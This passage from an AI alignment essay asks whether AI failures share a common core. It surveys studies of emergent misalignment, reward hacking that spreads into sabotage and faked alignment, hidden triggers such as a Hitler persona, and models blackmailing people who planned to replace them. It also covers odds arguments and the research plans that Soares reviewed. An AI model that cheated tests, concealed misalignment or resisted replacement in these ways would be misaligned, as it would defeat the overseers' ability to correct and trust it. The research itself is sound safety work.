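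Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, from its original training text. If fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, making the model more like a villain is an easy way to produce it. The model then also acquires the villain's other vices.

Later work on other models fits this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Turning up a single feature made an aligned model misbehave in up to 62 percent of its answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

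In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of one small model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They then looked at attention heads, the small parts of a network that pass information between words. Three of the five heads that contributed most to misalignment were the same in all three copies. When they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with output from the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial copy and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports copy, but only from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical copy. Replacing randomly chosen heads had much less effect. The test used only nine questions, and we might expect copies of one model to reuse the same parts.

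The evidence points to more than one cause, though. Six of OpenAI's ten features related to sarcasm, satire or understatement, and different features produced different misconduct. Turning up the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas turning up a satire feature did cause errors. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that bad training also weakens some features, and that turning these back up can realign a model. So a model may go wrong by becoming less like a good assistant as well as more like a bad character.

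### When cheating spreads

Developers rarely train a model on bad advice deliberately, but they often cause reward hacking by accident. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which is close to the failure in Yudkowsky's item 18.

Wang and colleagues studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with the tests for its programming tasks. The grading program didn't detect this, and by the end of training the model was trying to cheat about 80 percent of the time. A second model, trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader, hardly ever tried to cheat. Both models scored zero on the measure of broad misalignment. But the cheating model was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety oversight when that made a system more efficient. GPT-4o changed in similar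 ways after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of cheating.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a wider range of failures from a single cause. Their model learned to hack rewards in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products, then went on to commit sabotage and to pretend that it shared its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training did not remove these failures equally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent.

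The two companies used different models and measures, so it is hard to know why cheating spread further in Anthropic's study. It spread to deception in both studies, which makes a link between cheating and deception more credible than either study would alone.

### One sentence that weakens the link

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a simple way to limit the spread. They begin each fine-tuning example with an instruction to show the trait they do not want, then leave the instruction out at test time.

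In their simplest demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." greatly reduced the broad misconduct known as emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. The last dataset causes some misalignment even though nothing in it is harmful. The models still learned the narrow habit in their training data, so those trained on insecure code continued to write it.

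The meaning of the instruction matters. With insecure code, a meaningless string did not help, nor did a placebo sentence that resembled a working instruction but did not mention errors. Tan and colleagues think the method works because bad code is unsurprising from an assistant that has been told to be evil, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, add that the instructions that bring out a behaviour most strongly before training tend to suppress it best afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

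These results count against a tight connection between the narrow failure and the broad one, because a developer can remove most of the broad failure by adding a sentence, without removing the narrow one. The model still writes insecure code after inoculation, so a developer who wanted secure code would have to fix that some other way.

It can also have unwanted effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in other settings the method made two of six models more likely to comply when users explicitly asked for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a case in which it stopped a model from learning a trait the developers wanted.

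### Repairs that depend on the question

Emergent misalignment also looked easy to repair at first. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, but by the end of retraining that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

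Some of this speed may be an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The study used a different model and different data from OpenAI's, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it is a reason to check that result.

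Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. They call this conditional misalignment, and found it after every kind of repair they tested. The table gives some of the rates for prompts with cues that resembled the training examples.

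| Repair | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 10 percent harmless conversations into the insecure code | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Adding 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Having users request the insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculation, for a model trained on its own false trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 11.6% |

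The third row revises the result of one of the original controls. Betley and colleagues had found no misalignment in models trained on the educational version of the insecure code, but GPT-4.1 trained on that version showed some when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

Triggers can be hard to guess. In one experiment, a small share of the training examples gave personal details that matched Hitler's biography, always in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler in 31 percent of its answers in that format. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model rarely or never did so. But the rate rose to nearly 100 percent when the instruction was present, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some versions.

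The size of the remaining problem varies a lot, and a rate of 0.41 percent in a rare context is a real improvement. Dubiński and colleagues also found that less of the problem remained after inoculation when the model trained on its own answers or on written reasoning, as Anthropic's model does. They still think the repairs may be worthwhile if developers know the limits of these repairs.

When a trigger brings the misconduct back, it is broad again, which matters for whether the failures share a core. A cue about fishing, for example, brings back more than bad recipes. The repairs seem to have confined the whole group of failures to a narrower set of situations without breaking it up. This resembles Yudkowsky's prediction in item 12 that a problem suppressed by a patch will return under new conditions.

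### Where the failures come apart

The spread doesn't always happen. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights, and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned, but only two of the other 12 did so in both of their training runs. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In 71 percent of the affected runs, the researchers could stop training early enough to avoid the misalignment and still keep at least 90 percent of that skill.

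Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, misaligned all 12 models tested, and stopping the training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the trained skill. Questions about harm are much closer to medicine than to code, so some of this misalignment may be the trained habit itself rather than a spread to other habits.

They also checked whether misalignment and untruthfulness went together. After training on code, seven runs became significantly misaligned and 13 became significantly less truthful, but only five did both. The seven misaligned runs were 28 percent of the total, so there were about 25 runs. If the two failures were unrelated, about 7 × 13 / 25 runs, or between three and four, would show both by chance, which is only slightly fewer than five. The numbers are small, but they support the researchers' description of the two failures as "partially independent".

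Rao and colleagues also found that their misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong change on a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Someone who tested only for compliance would have missed the problem.

The most detailed comparison is EMERGE, a set of 3,202 test questions on eight kinds of misconduct. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used it on eight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 bad datasets. They removed test questions on the same subject as the training, and for 12 of the datasets they trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed. For each kind of misconduct, they measured the increase as a share of the room left for it to increase:

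(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived people in 60 percent of cases before the training and 77 percent afterwards would score 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43.

That is about the average score for deception in one of the newer models, Gemma-4-31B. Deception was almost the only kind of misconduct that increased in this model, and its scores for the other seven kinds, including discrimination, abuse and help with dangerous weapons, were all below 0.07. In Ministral-3-14B, by contrast, seven of the eight scores were above 0.4, though this model also lost some general ability, which may account for part of the increase.

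Domingues and colleagues then tested how well the usual single rate, from Betley's eight questions, predicts a model's profile. It accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation across the eight kinds of misconduct, a large share for one number, which suggests that the failures do tend to increase together. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind, most often deception. The overall rate predicts deception worst, though deception is probably the failure that matters most to Yudkowsky's argument.

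### Correlations across many models

All these experiments involve damaging a model and observing what happens. Another approach is to test models as released and check whether those that do well on one test also do well on others.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 leading models on 904 realistic scenarios that they wrote or generated. The scenarios covered 37 kinds of behaviour, such as resisting flattery, protecting privacy and accepting correction, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses. Ninety-five percent of the correlations between behaviours were positive. A single underlying score for each model accounted for 60.2 percent of the variation, and the next largest factor accounted for 7.8 percent. They compare this score to the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests.

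The result has at least three possible explanations besides a common cause inside the models. One is that more capable models may do better at everything. The general alignment score had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of capability, so capability could account for about 52 percent of the variation in that score. A rough calculation suggests that controlling for capability would shrink the common factor by about half, from 60.2 percent of the total variation to about 29 percent.

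Developers also differ in how much effort they put into safety. The three best models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the nine worst all had public weights. A company that works hard on honesty probably works hard on privacy too, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this could produce the whole pattern.

The scoring may also account for some of the similarity between the 37 scores. Claude's scores agreed well with those of human raters, but when a response was bad, Claude and the humans seldom picked the same faults. If Claude partly scored a general impression, the scores would look more alike than the behaviours are.

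Self-preservation was the one exception, with a slightly negative but almost negligible relation to the general score. This matters because resistance to shutdown is central to item 23 and to Soares's argument. In OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved AIs, the test that did not improve with the others also concerned a model facing replacement. These are only two results, and the statistics are shaky with 24 models and 37 behaviours, but they suggest that general good behaviour may not include accepting shutdown.

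A narrower study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), found a similar pattern when it analysed which harmful requests models refuse. One factor dominated, with refusals on very different subjects rising and falling together. But refusal is a single skill applied to many subjects, so this result is less surprising than finding a separate factor for each subject would be.

### What kind of core this supports

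Of the five meanings of "one core", the causal one has the most support. When researchers strengthened or weakened a suspected cause, several failures changed in response, including some that no one had trained for. But these were mainly the kinds of misconduct one would expect from a bad character in a story. In OpenAI's experiments, reward hacking increased deception without producing the broader pattern, and two of the features that most increased deceptive behaviour or sabotage concerned lying and crime, not the toxic persona.

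The statistical reading also has some support, though probably about half as much as the headline correlations suggest. The evidence for a shared solution is weaker. Clean data, inoculation and early stopping each reduce many failures at once but leave the narrow habit, the conditional misconduct, or both in place.

The persona also doesn't look like a bottleneck, because developers have limited the spread without directly editing any persona feature. They have done so by changing an instruction, stopping training sooner, slowing it down and cleaning the data. None of the experiments shows that one problem reduces to another, since nobody has turned a solution to one into a solution to another.

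The results are mixed on whether the failures are separable. An easy fix breaks the link between two failures, which suggests that people can treat them one at a time. But conditional misalignment suggests that people may think they have fixed the first failure when they haven't.

### Would the same links exist in a superintelligence?

The failures in these experiments probably occur together because they occur together in human writing. Villains in fiction tend to be dishonest, cruel and greedy for power all at once. A system that learned mostly by acting, and much less by imitating people, might not organize its behaviour around characters, so its failures could be less connected than those of today's models.

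The failures could also be connected through a system's goals. Soares expects restraints to fail together because a capable system would find that they all hinder its goals. A system could reach that conclusion without a toxic persona, so amplifying such a persona doesn't test his explanation. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence for the sharp left turn, even though both involve many failures at once.

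Tests of behaviour can also miss a model that conceals its misalignment. A model that praises Nazis when someone mentions boredom is visibly misaligned, but the system Yudkowsky describes in item 14 would behave well until it could win. It would therefore score well on all 37 of Petrova and Burden's behaviours, and the correlations would be high without indicating what it was going to do.

The tests also measure misconduct, but many of Yudkowsky's items describe problems people face in dealing with an AI. Finding that abuse and discrimination increase together does not help us judge whether progress on the problem of training against a detector (item 27) would help with plans that are too complicated to check (item 28).

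Even the effect of model size is unclear. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility, and the two newest models they tested were the least affected. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, but Domingues and colleagues suspect its unusual design limited which parts of the model the fine-tuning could change.

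The links between failures also give some reason for optimism, because if bad traits come as a group, good ones may too. Petrova and Burden suggest that training a model on one good behaviour could improve others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* calls personas an especially tractable way to steer how models behave in new situations. Someone with Christiano's outlook could add that researchers found this failure in harmless models, traced it to internal features and had a partial remedy within a year, which is roughly how he expects the work to go.

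Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could interpret the same year's results differently. When researchers trained a model to write bad code, it also expressed admiration for Nazis, which fits his claim in item 16 that training on an objective does not determine what a system learns to pursue. After further training removed this behavior, some of it came back when a prompt resembled the coding examples.

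Both descriptions are accurate. To choose between them, researchers would have to repair a model, make it much more capable without repeating the repair, and then check for the old failures both with and without cues, which none of these studies did.

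## How does the answer change the odds of success?

Two people who agree on how hard each technical item on Yudkowsky's list is could still put the chance of survival at 25 percent and 0.02 percent if they disagree about whether success on one item makes success on the others more likely. Anyone who uses the list to estimate the risk from AI therefore has to make an assumption about how the items are connected, even if it is that they are independent.

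### Twenty problems and one research field

The simplest assumption is that the problems are independent, so that knowing whether researchers solved one is no help in predicting whether they will solve another. If there are n such problems and researchers have the same chance p of solving each in time, the chance that they solve them all is:

p^n

Christiano counts roughly 20 technical difficulties on the list. If researchers have an independent 90 percent chance of solving each one, their chance of solving all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of solving all 20, they would need about a 99.5 percent chance on each.

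But the problems are not independent if the same people work on all of them, with the same tools and the same deadline. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the field is up to the task, in which case it solves each problem with probability 0.99. Otherwise it solves each with probability 0.5. The chance of solving all 20 is then:

0.3 × 0.99^20 + 0.7 × 0.5^20 ≈ 0.25

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, because a field with a 50% chance of solving each problem has less than a one-in-a-million chance of solving all 20.

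A forecaster who considered the problems one at a time would give each a chance of success of 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.647. That is correct for any single problem, but multiplying 20 such chances as if the problems were independent gives about 0.0002, which is more than a thousand times too low. A common factor can therefore make the odds of solving a long list of problems much better than they look.

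In this example, the common factor is the quality of the field, and the problems may have nothing else in common. So the odds depend on "one core" in the statistical sense, meaning that successes on different problems are correlated. A single technical cause could produce this correlation, but so could talented researchers or ample time.

Grouping the items into fewer problems doesn't automatically improve the odds. If researchers had an independent 90 percent chance of solving each problem, they would have a 6 percent chance of solving all 27 and a 59 percent chance of solving all of them if there were only five. But if each of the five covered several of the original items, it would presumably be harder than any one of those items, and 90 percent would be too high. A single core problem could easily be hard enough that researchers had only a 6 percent chance of solving it.

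### What Soares concedes

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published in July 2022, Soares explains why he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. Some people had told him that he seemed to be predicting an improbable chain of events. He replies that survival is the improbable outcome, because people would have to avoid many possible failures, any one of which would be enough to cause ruin.

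He lists about fifteen conditions in three groups. The first group, on the state of the world, requires that some way exists to prevent disaster using an early AGI that people can align, and that a leading developer knows about it, accepts it and has enough time to carry it out. The second group is technical and requires researchers to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and to work in a way that lets their results accumulate. The last group concerns the developer, whose managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and whose staff must not leak the technology or split into rival teams.

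Only one of these groups is technical, so a single insight that resolved all 27 technical items would still leave the other two groups unresolved. However, Soares allows that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor teamwork or poor global coordination.

He accepts that the fifteen conditions are correlated, especially through human competence, because a society that can meet one is more likely to meet the others. The chance of survival is therefore greater than the product of the separate chances, so he doesn't multiply them together. He also concedes that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. He doesn't find this very comforting, and cites the US government's response to Covid-19, which he says included banning private testing.

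This limit is slightly less firm than Soares suggests, because even a competent field can fail. In the example above, the chance of solving everything falls from 25 percent with 20 problems to 20 percent with 40 and 11 percent with 100. It would stay at 30 percent only if a competent field never failed. But the decline is slow enough that someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the field is up to the task has little reason to despair on learning that the list is twice as long as expected. A pessimist who wanted to change that person's mind would have to argue about the field's competence.

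Commenters on Soares's essay pointed out ways to survive that his model omits. One objected that Soares assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Bensinger defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass, citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human thought about Go after roughly three days of playing against itself. Another commenter noted that AGI might be further away than Soares thinks, or become powerful very slowly. Any of these possibilities could let people survive without meeting all fifteen conditions, so leaving them out makes survival look less likely than it is.

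### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each stage and therefore about a 2 percent chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent.

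In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to illustrate three mistakes. People forget to update their beliefs as they imagine each stage succeeding, although a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than they thought. They overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage. They also prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

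The multiplication itself is sound if the probabilities are conditional:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Several readers therefore objected to calling the method a fallacy. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments, had used it all the time. The method is hard to use because correct conditional probabilities can look absurdly confident. In the example with 20 problems, a forecaster should give the first problem a 65 percent chance of being solved. If researchers solve the first five, the chance that the field is up to the task rises from 30 to 93 percent, and the forecaster should give the sixth problem about 96 percent, a figure few people would dare to give for an unsolved alignment problem.

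Soares thinks this mistake has made AI look too safe. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 5 percent chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises in his main text and three in an appendix. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objects that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n premises will end up with a probability near 1/2^n, whatever the subject. That is 1.6 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

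Soares's own estimates also depended on the number of premises. He got 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six, and took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the problem either.

A pessimist can make the same mistake in the other direction by dividing survival, rather than disaster, into stages. Soares illustrates this with an argument that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. If the chances of these are 50, 75 and 60 percent, multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He says these aren't his own numbers. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, since even a mediocre field could perhaps solve an easy problem.

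An alignment researcher at MIRI gives a more extreme example. Someone with no particular views about the year 2093 might find a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence that year reasonable. Using the same figure for every year of a century gives a 63 percent chance that everyone dies, although the forecaster has learned nothing about AI. Yudkowsky says he never reasons by multiplying stages, but a reader who gives each item on his list a 90 percent chance and multiplies them makes the same mistake.

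People can also exaggerate a danger by adding up the chances of many separate ways it could happen and slightly overestimating each one. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes that people rarely do this sum explicitly. They are more likely to just say that the case for something is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimates implicit. The warning applies to anyone who accepts the title of Soares's essay without asking how likely each failure is and how much the failures overlap.

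Carlsmith suggests making the shared factor a premise of its own. If Trump's talent as a campaigner affects every stage, a forecaster should first estimate how likely he is to have it. In the example with 20 problems, the shared factor is whether the field is up to the task, which has a 30 percent chance of being true.

For AI, Carlsmith proposes three such factors: a sudden and concentrated rise in capabilities, civilization's general incompetence, and "Eliezer is right about stuff". The last is about the forecaster's beliefs. The difficulty of alignment probably doesn't affect how well governments respond to it. But if a forecaster is pessimistic about both because Yudkowsky seems to have good judgement, evidence that he is wrong about one should make the forecaster less pessimistic about the other. So a forecaster's estimates for two problems can reasonably be correlated even when the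 problems themselves are unrelated.

### Many hopes instead of many hazards

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that hopes, like dangers, can be disjunctive. If any one of several approaches would be enough, a pessimist has to explain why they will all fail. He thinks hopes may be even more disjunctive than dangers, because people will be trying to solve alignment in nearly any future, while AI systems will be trying to cause trouble only if those people have already failed at significant parts of the problem. His research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks much of the chance of survival comes from easier cases.

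If n hopes are independent and each has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten independent plans each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Someone could therefore be pessimistic about every plan and still expect people to survive.

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reasons roughly like this in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He considers five ways to avoid disaster and estimates the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

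| Way to avoid disaster | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Present training methods are enough to align them | 70% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% |
| AI causes a near miss and people shut it down | 60% |
| AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. He considers this risk insanely high, though it is far below Soares's estimate.

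A commenter objected that errors in the five estimates are probably correlated. The blogger had tried to allow for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier failures, but the MIRI researcher doubts that he adjusted enough. Suppose he gave the pessimists' whole picture of AI a 10 percent chance of being right, and thought disaster 90 percent likely if it was. His overall estimate of disaster would rise from 2.6 to about 11 percent, even though he still thought his own picture much more likely.

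Omitting a way humanity might survive has the opposite effect. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses four kinds of story in which humanity survives to estimate the risk. Calculations of this kind count every future outside the listed stories as a disaster, so they overstate the risk if there are other ways to survive.

A single obstacle can do much more damage to a list of hopes. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that some obstacle defeats all ten of the hopes in the earlier example, and that each works half the time if the obstacle is absent. Each hope still has a 10 percent chance. But the chance that at least one works falls from 65 percent to:

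0.2 × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 0.20

Ten more hopes of the same kind would leave the total chance of success at about 20 percent, but reducing the chance of the obstacle from 80 to 70 percent would raise it to 30 percent.

Any of the proposed cores could be such an obstacle. The sharp left turn, for example, might undo every alignment technique at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such obstacles by comparing seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. They were interested in defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in case some fail. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, and 10 percent when they always fail together.

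The conditions under which alignment techniques can fail overlap a lot. Three of the techniques add relatively little to the cost of current training: rewarding a model according to human ratings, rewarding it according to AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three can fail under the same five conditions, which include large jumps in capability and deception that appears early in training.

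Six of the seven techniques could fail if AI systems generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways, a condition close to the narrower version of the sharp left turn. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. Among the other six, one technique can sometimes work where another fails. For example, dangerous generalization is the only weakness shared by having AIs debate in front of a human judge and editing a model's internal representations.

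This is some evidence for a shared obstacle, specifically the one Soares emphasizes. But Dung and Mai judged only whether each condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure, and they call their analysis highly exploratory, so it doesn't justify a figure as high as 80 percent. They also considered only techniques for training and designing AI systems. An international ban doesn't depend on how alignment generalizes, so it could succeed even if all seven techniques fail. General human incompetence, which Soares emphasizes in his other argument, could make both the techniques and the ban fail.

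### Which side a core helps

The table compares the two examples. In each row, the chance for a single problem or hope is the same whether or not there is a shared factor.

| What survival requires | Chance for each | Overall, if independent | Overall, with the shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all 20 problems | 64.7% | 0.02% | 25% |
| At least one of ten hopes working | 10% | 65% | 20% |

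The shared factor makes results more alike, so researchers are more likely to solve all the problems, or to fail at many of them, than if the results were independent. It also makes the hopes more likely to fail together, which lowers the odds that at least one succeeds.

The two calculations also combine, since a plan usually requires people to solve several problems. If ten plans each depend on five independent problems, and people have a 63 percent chance of solving each problem, then each plan has about a 10 percent chance of working. If no two plans share a problem, the chance that at least one plan works is about 65 percent. If all ten depend on the same five problems, that chance is still about 10 percent, because the plans succeed or fail together. The five shared problems are then bottlenecks, and having nine more plans doesn't improve the odds, even though the problems have no common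 cause.

If the problems share one core difficulty that defeats every plan, a pessimist can argue that having many plans is little comfort. But a core also weakens the argument that success is unlikely because there are many hazards to survive. If the items on Yudkowsky's list would mostly be solved together or not at all, the odds of surviving each one should not be multiplied as if they were independent. A pessimist who believes in a core has to show that people are unlikely to overcome it in time, and the length of the list is very little help with that.

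## Should research aim at the core or at the separate problems?

If one solution would deal with most of the technical items on Yudkowsky's list, nearly every alignment researcher should be looking for it. If the items are separable, researchers should divide them up and start with the ones that will matter soonest. If one item is a bottleneck, somebody has to solve it, but the rest of the work is still necessary, so the field has to decide how many people should work on the bottleneck. Most of the real disagreement is about that number, and about whether anyone understands the supposed core well enough to work on it directly.

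### Would the plan survive the turn?

In the July 2022 follow-up to his essay on the sharp left turn, Soares reviewed about fifteen research plans and asked whether each would still work after the turn. He quoted only two of the researchers he criticized, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who had asked him to, and paraphrased the rest. The review is therefore better evidence of what Soares wants from a plan than of what the plans can do.

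One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares asks how developers would make a system truthful and keep it truthful through the turn. He thinks this is harder than building his imaginary diamond-maker, because a definition of truth has to cover what the operators believe and which ways of translating the AI's foreign concepts would count as manipulating the operators.

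Another plan is to train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, including any thoughts of deception. Soares expects the AI's new concepts to become unreadable to this second system at the turn. If the second system is capable enough to keep up, it has gone through the turn too, and developers need a reason to trust its reports, which returns them to the problem of making an AI truthful. He makes a similar objection to Eric Drexler's proposal to divide work among many narrow AI services, arguing that either the services are too limited to matter or one of them is generally intelligent enough to bring back the whole alignment problem.

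Soares is kinder to John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that useful concepts have a common format, which depends on the mathematics of the world and not on the mind that uses them. Understanding this format might let people find a concept inside an AI and aim the AI at it, even after the AI had reorganized its thinking. Soares doubts this but approves of the attempt because success would solve a big part of the problem.

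He also strongly supports interpretability research. But it could solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI had a design that people could aim, and people understood it deeply enough to do so. He is sceptical of all three and thinks current researchers are pursuing much more modest goals.

Soares's test therefore shows whether anyone is attempting the problem he considers central, not how likely a plan is to succeed. Wentworth's plan passes even though Soares expects it to fail, and a plan for AI companies to cooperate doesn't pass even though he would like people to try it. The test is a good way to spot neglect of the central problem, but it doesn't rank plans well by how much they would help.

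He counts four or five approaches that could help with the core problem if they succeeded. Two more might add a little safety if somebody else solved it, and at least nine assume the problem away or try to avoid it. MIRI supports about three of the approaches in the first group. He says this is no coincidence, since MIRI funds or offers to fund nearly everyone whose work he thinks could help with the core.

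Soares does not want everyone to switch. He compares the field to a set of contingency plans with nobody working on Plan A. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated" agendas like Wentworth's, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even if he expected each agenda to fail. A hundred independent agendas with a 1 percent chance each would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, but agendas aimed at one problem could easily share an obstacle. Soares guesses that the directions MIRI supports would take a century at their recent pace, and the same might be true of many others.

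Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on truthfulness Soares had criticized, agreed in the comments that more people should aim at the central problems, but said his project was never meant to solve the hard part. He said it might leave society better prepared and might attract talented people to questions that overlap with alignment. He added that he could not see the hard part clearly, and that tackling it directly too early might produce work he would later think had missed the point. He preferred to work on several related problems and check occasionally whether the central one had become clearer.

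This is a good reply because the people who have looked for a core have not agreed on one. A researcher who decides to work on the core still has to choose among candidates such as distribution shift and competence before correction, which require different research.

### What division has going for it

Developers are fairly good at fixing failures they can see. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). In early 2025, several companies' models cheated on programming tests, lied, or were willing to blackmail people who planned to replace them. Anthropic treated the willingness to blackmail with some example answers, some training prompts, and synthetic data for its reward model. Leike says it almost disappeared from the company's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

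In Anthropic's main test of alignment, one AI puts the model in a tempting situation and another AI judges what it does. Leike calls this measure very imperfect, and a model may behave well because it recognizes a test. But when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved. Leike concludes that suspicion explains only a small part of the progress. Experiments on conditional misalignment call for more caution because some repaired models failed again when a prompt resembled their training data.

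Partial fixes can also give researchers more time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, makes this argument for AI control, which means preventing a misaligned model from doing harm. If researchers can stop such a model from sabotaging their work, they can still get useful alignment research from it, at least up to some level of capability. The extra time is much more useful if someone uses it to work on the problems that control will not solve.

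### How Google DeepMind divides the problem

The most detailed plan of this kind is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It groups severe risks by the precautions they require and concentrates on misuse and misalignment, setting aside honest mistakes by AI systems and harms that arise from the interaction of many people and systems. Against misalignment, it proposes training the AI to be aligned and limiting the damage if that training fails. The table lists the plan's main parts, with one possible matching to Yudkowsky's items.

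| Part | How it would work | Items it has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers, which helps a person judge work that is too hard to check alone | 20, 28, 35 |
| Robust training | Developers look for situations where the AI behaves badly and add them to its training | 10, 16 |
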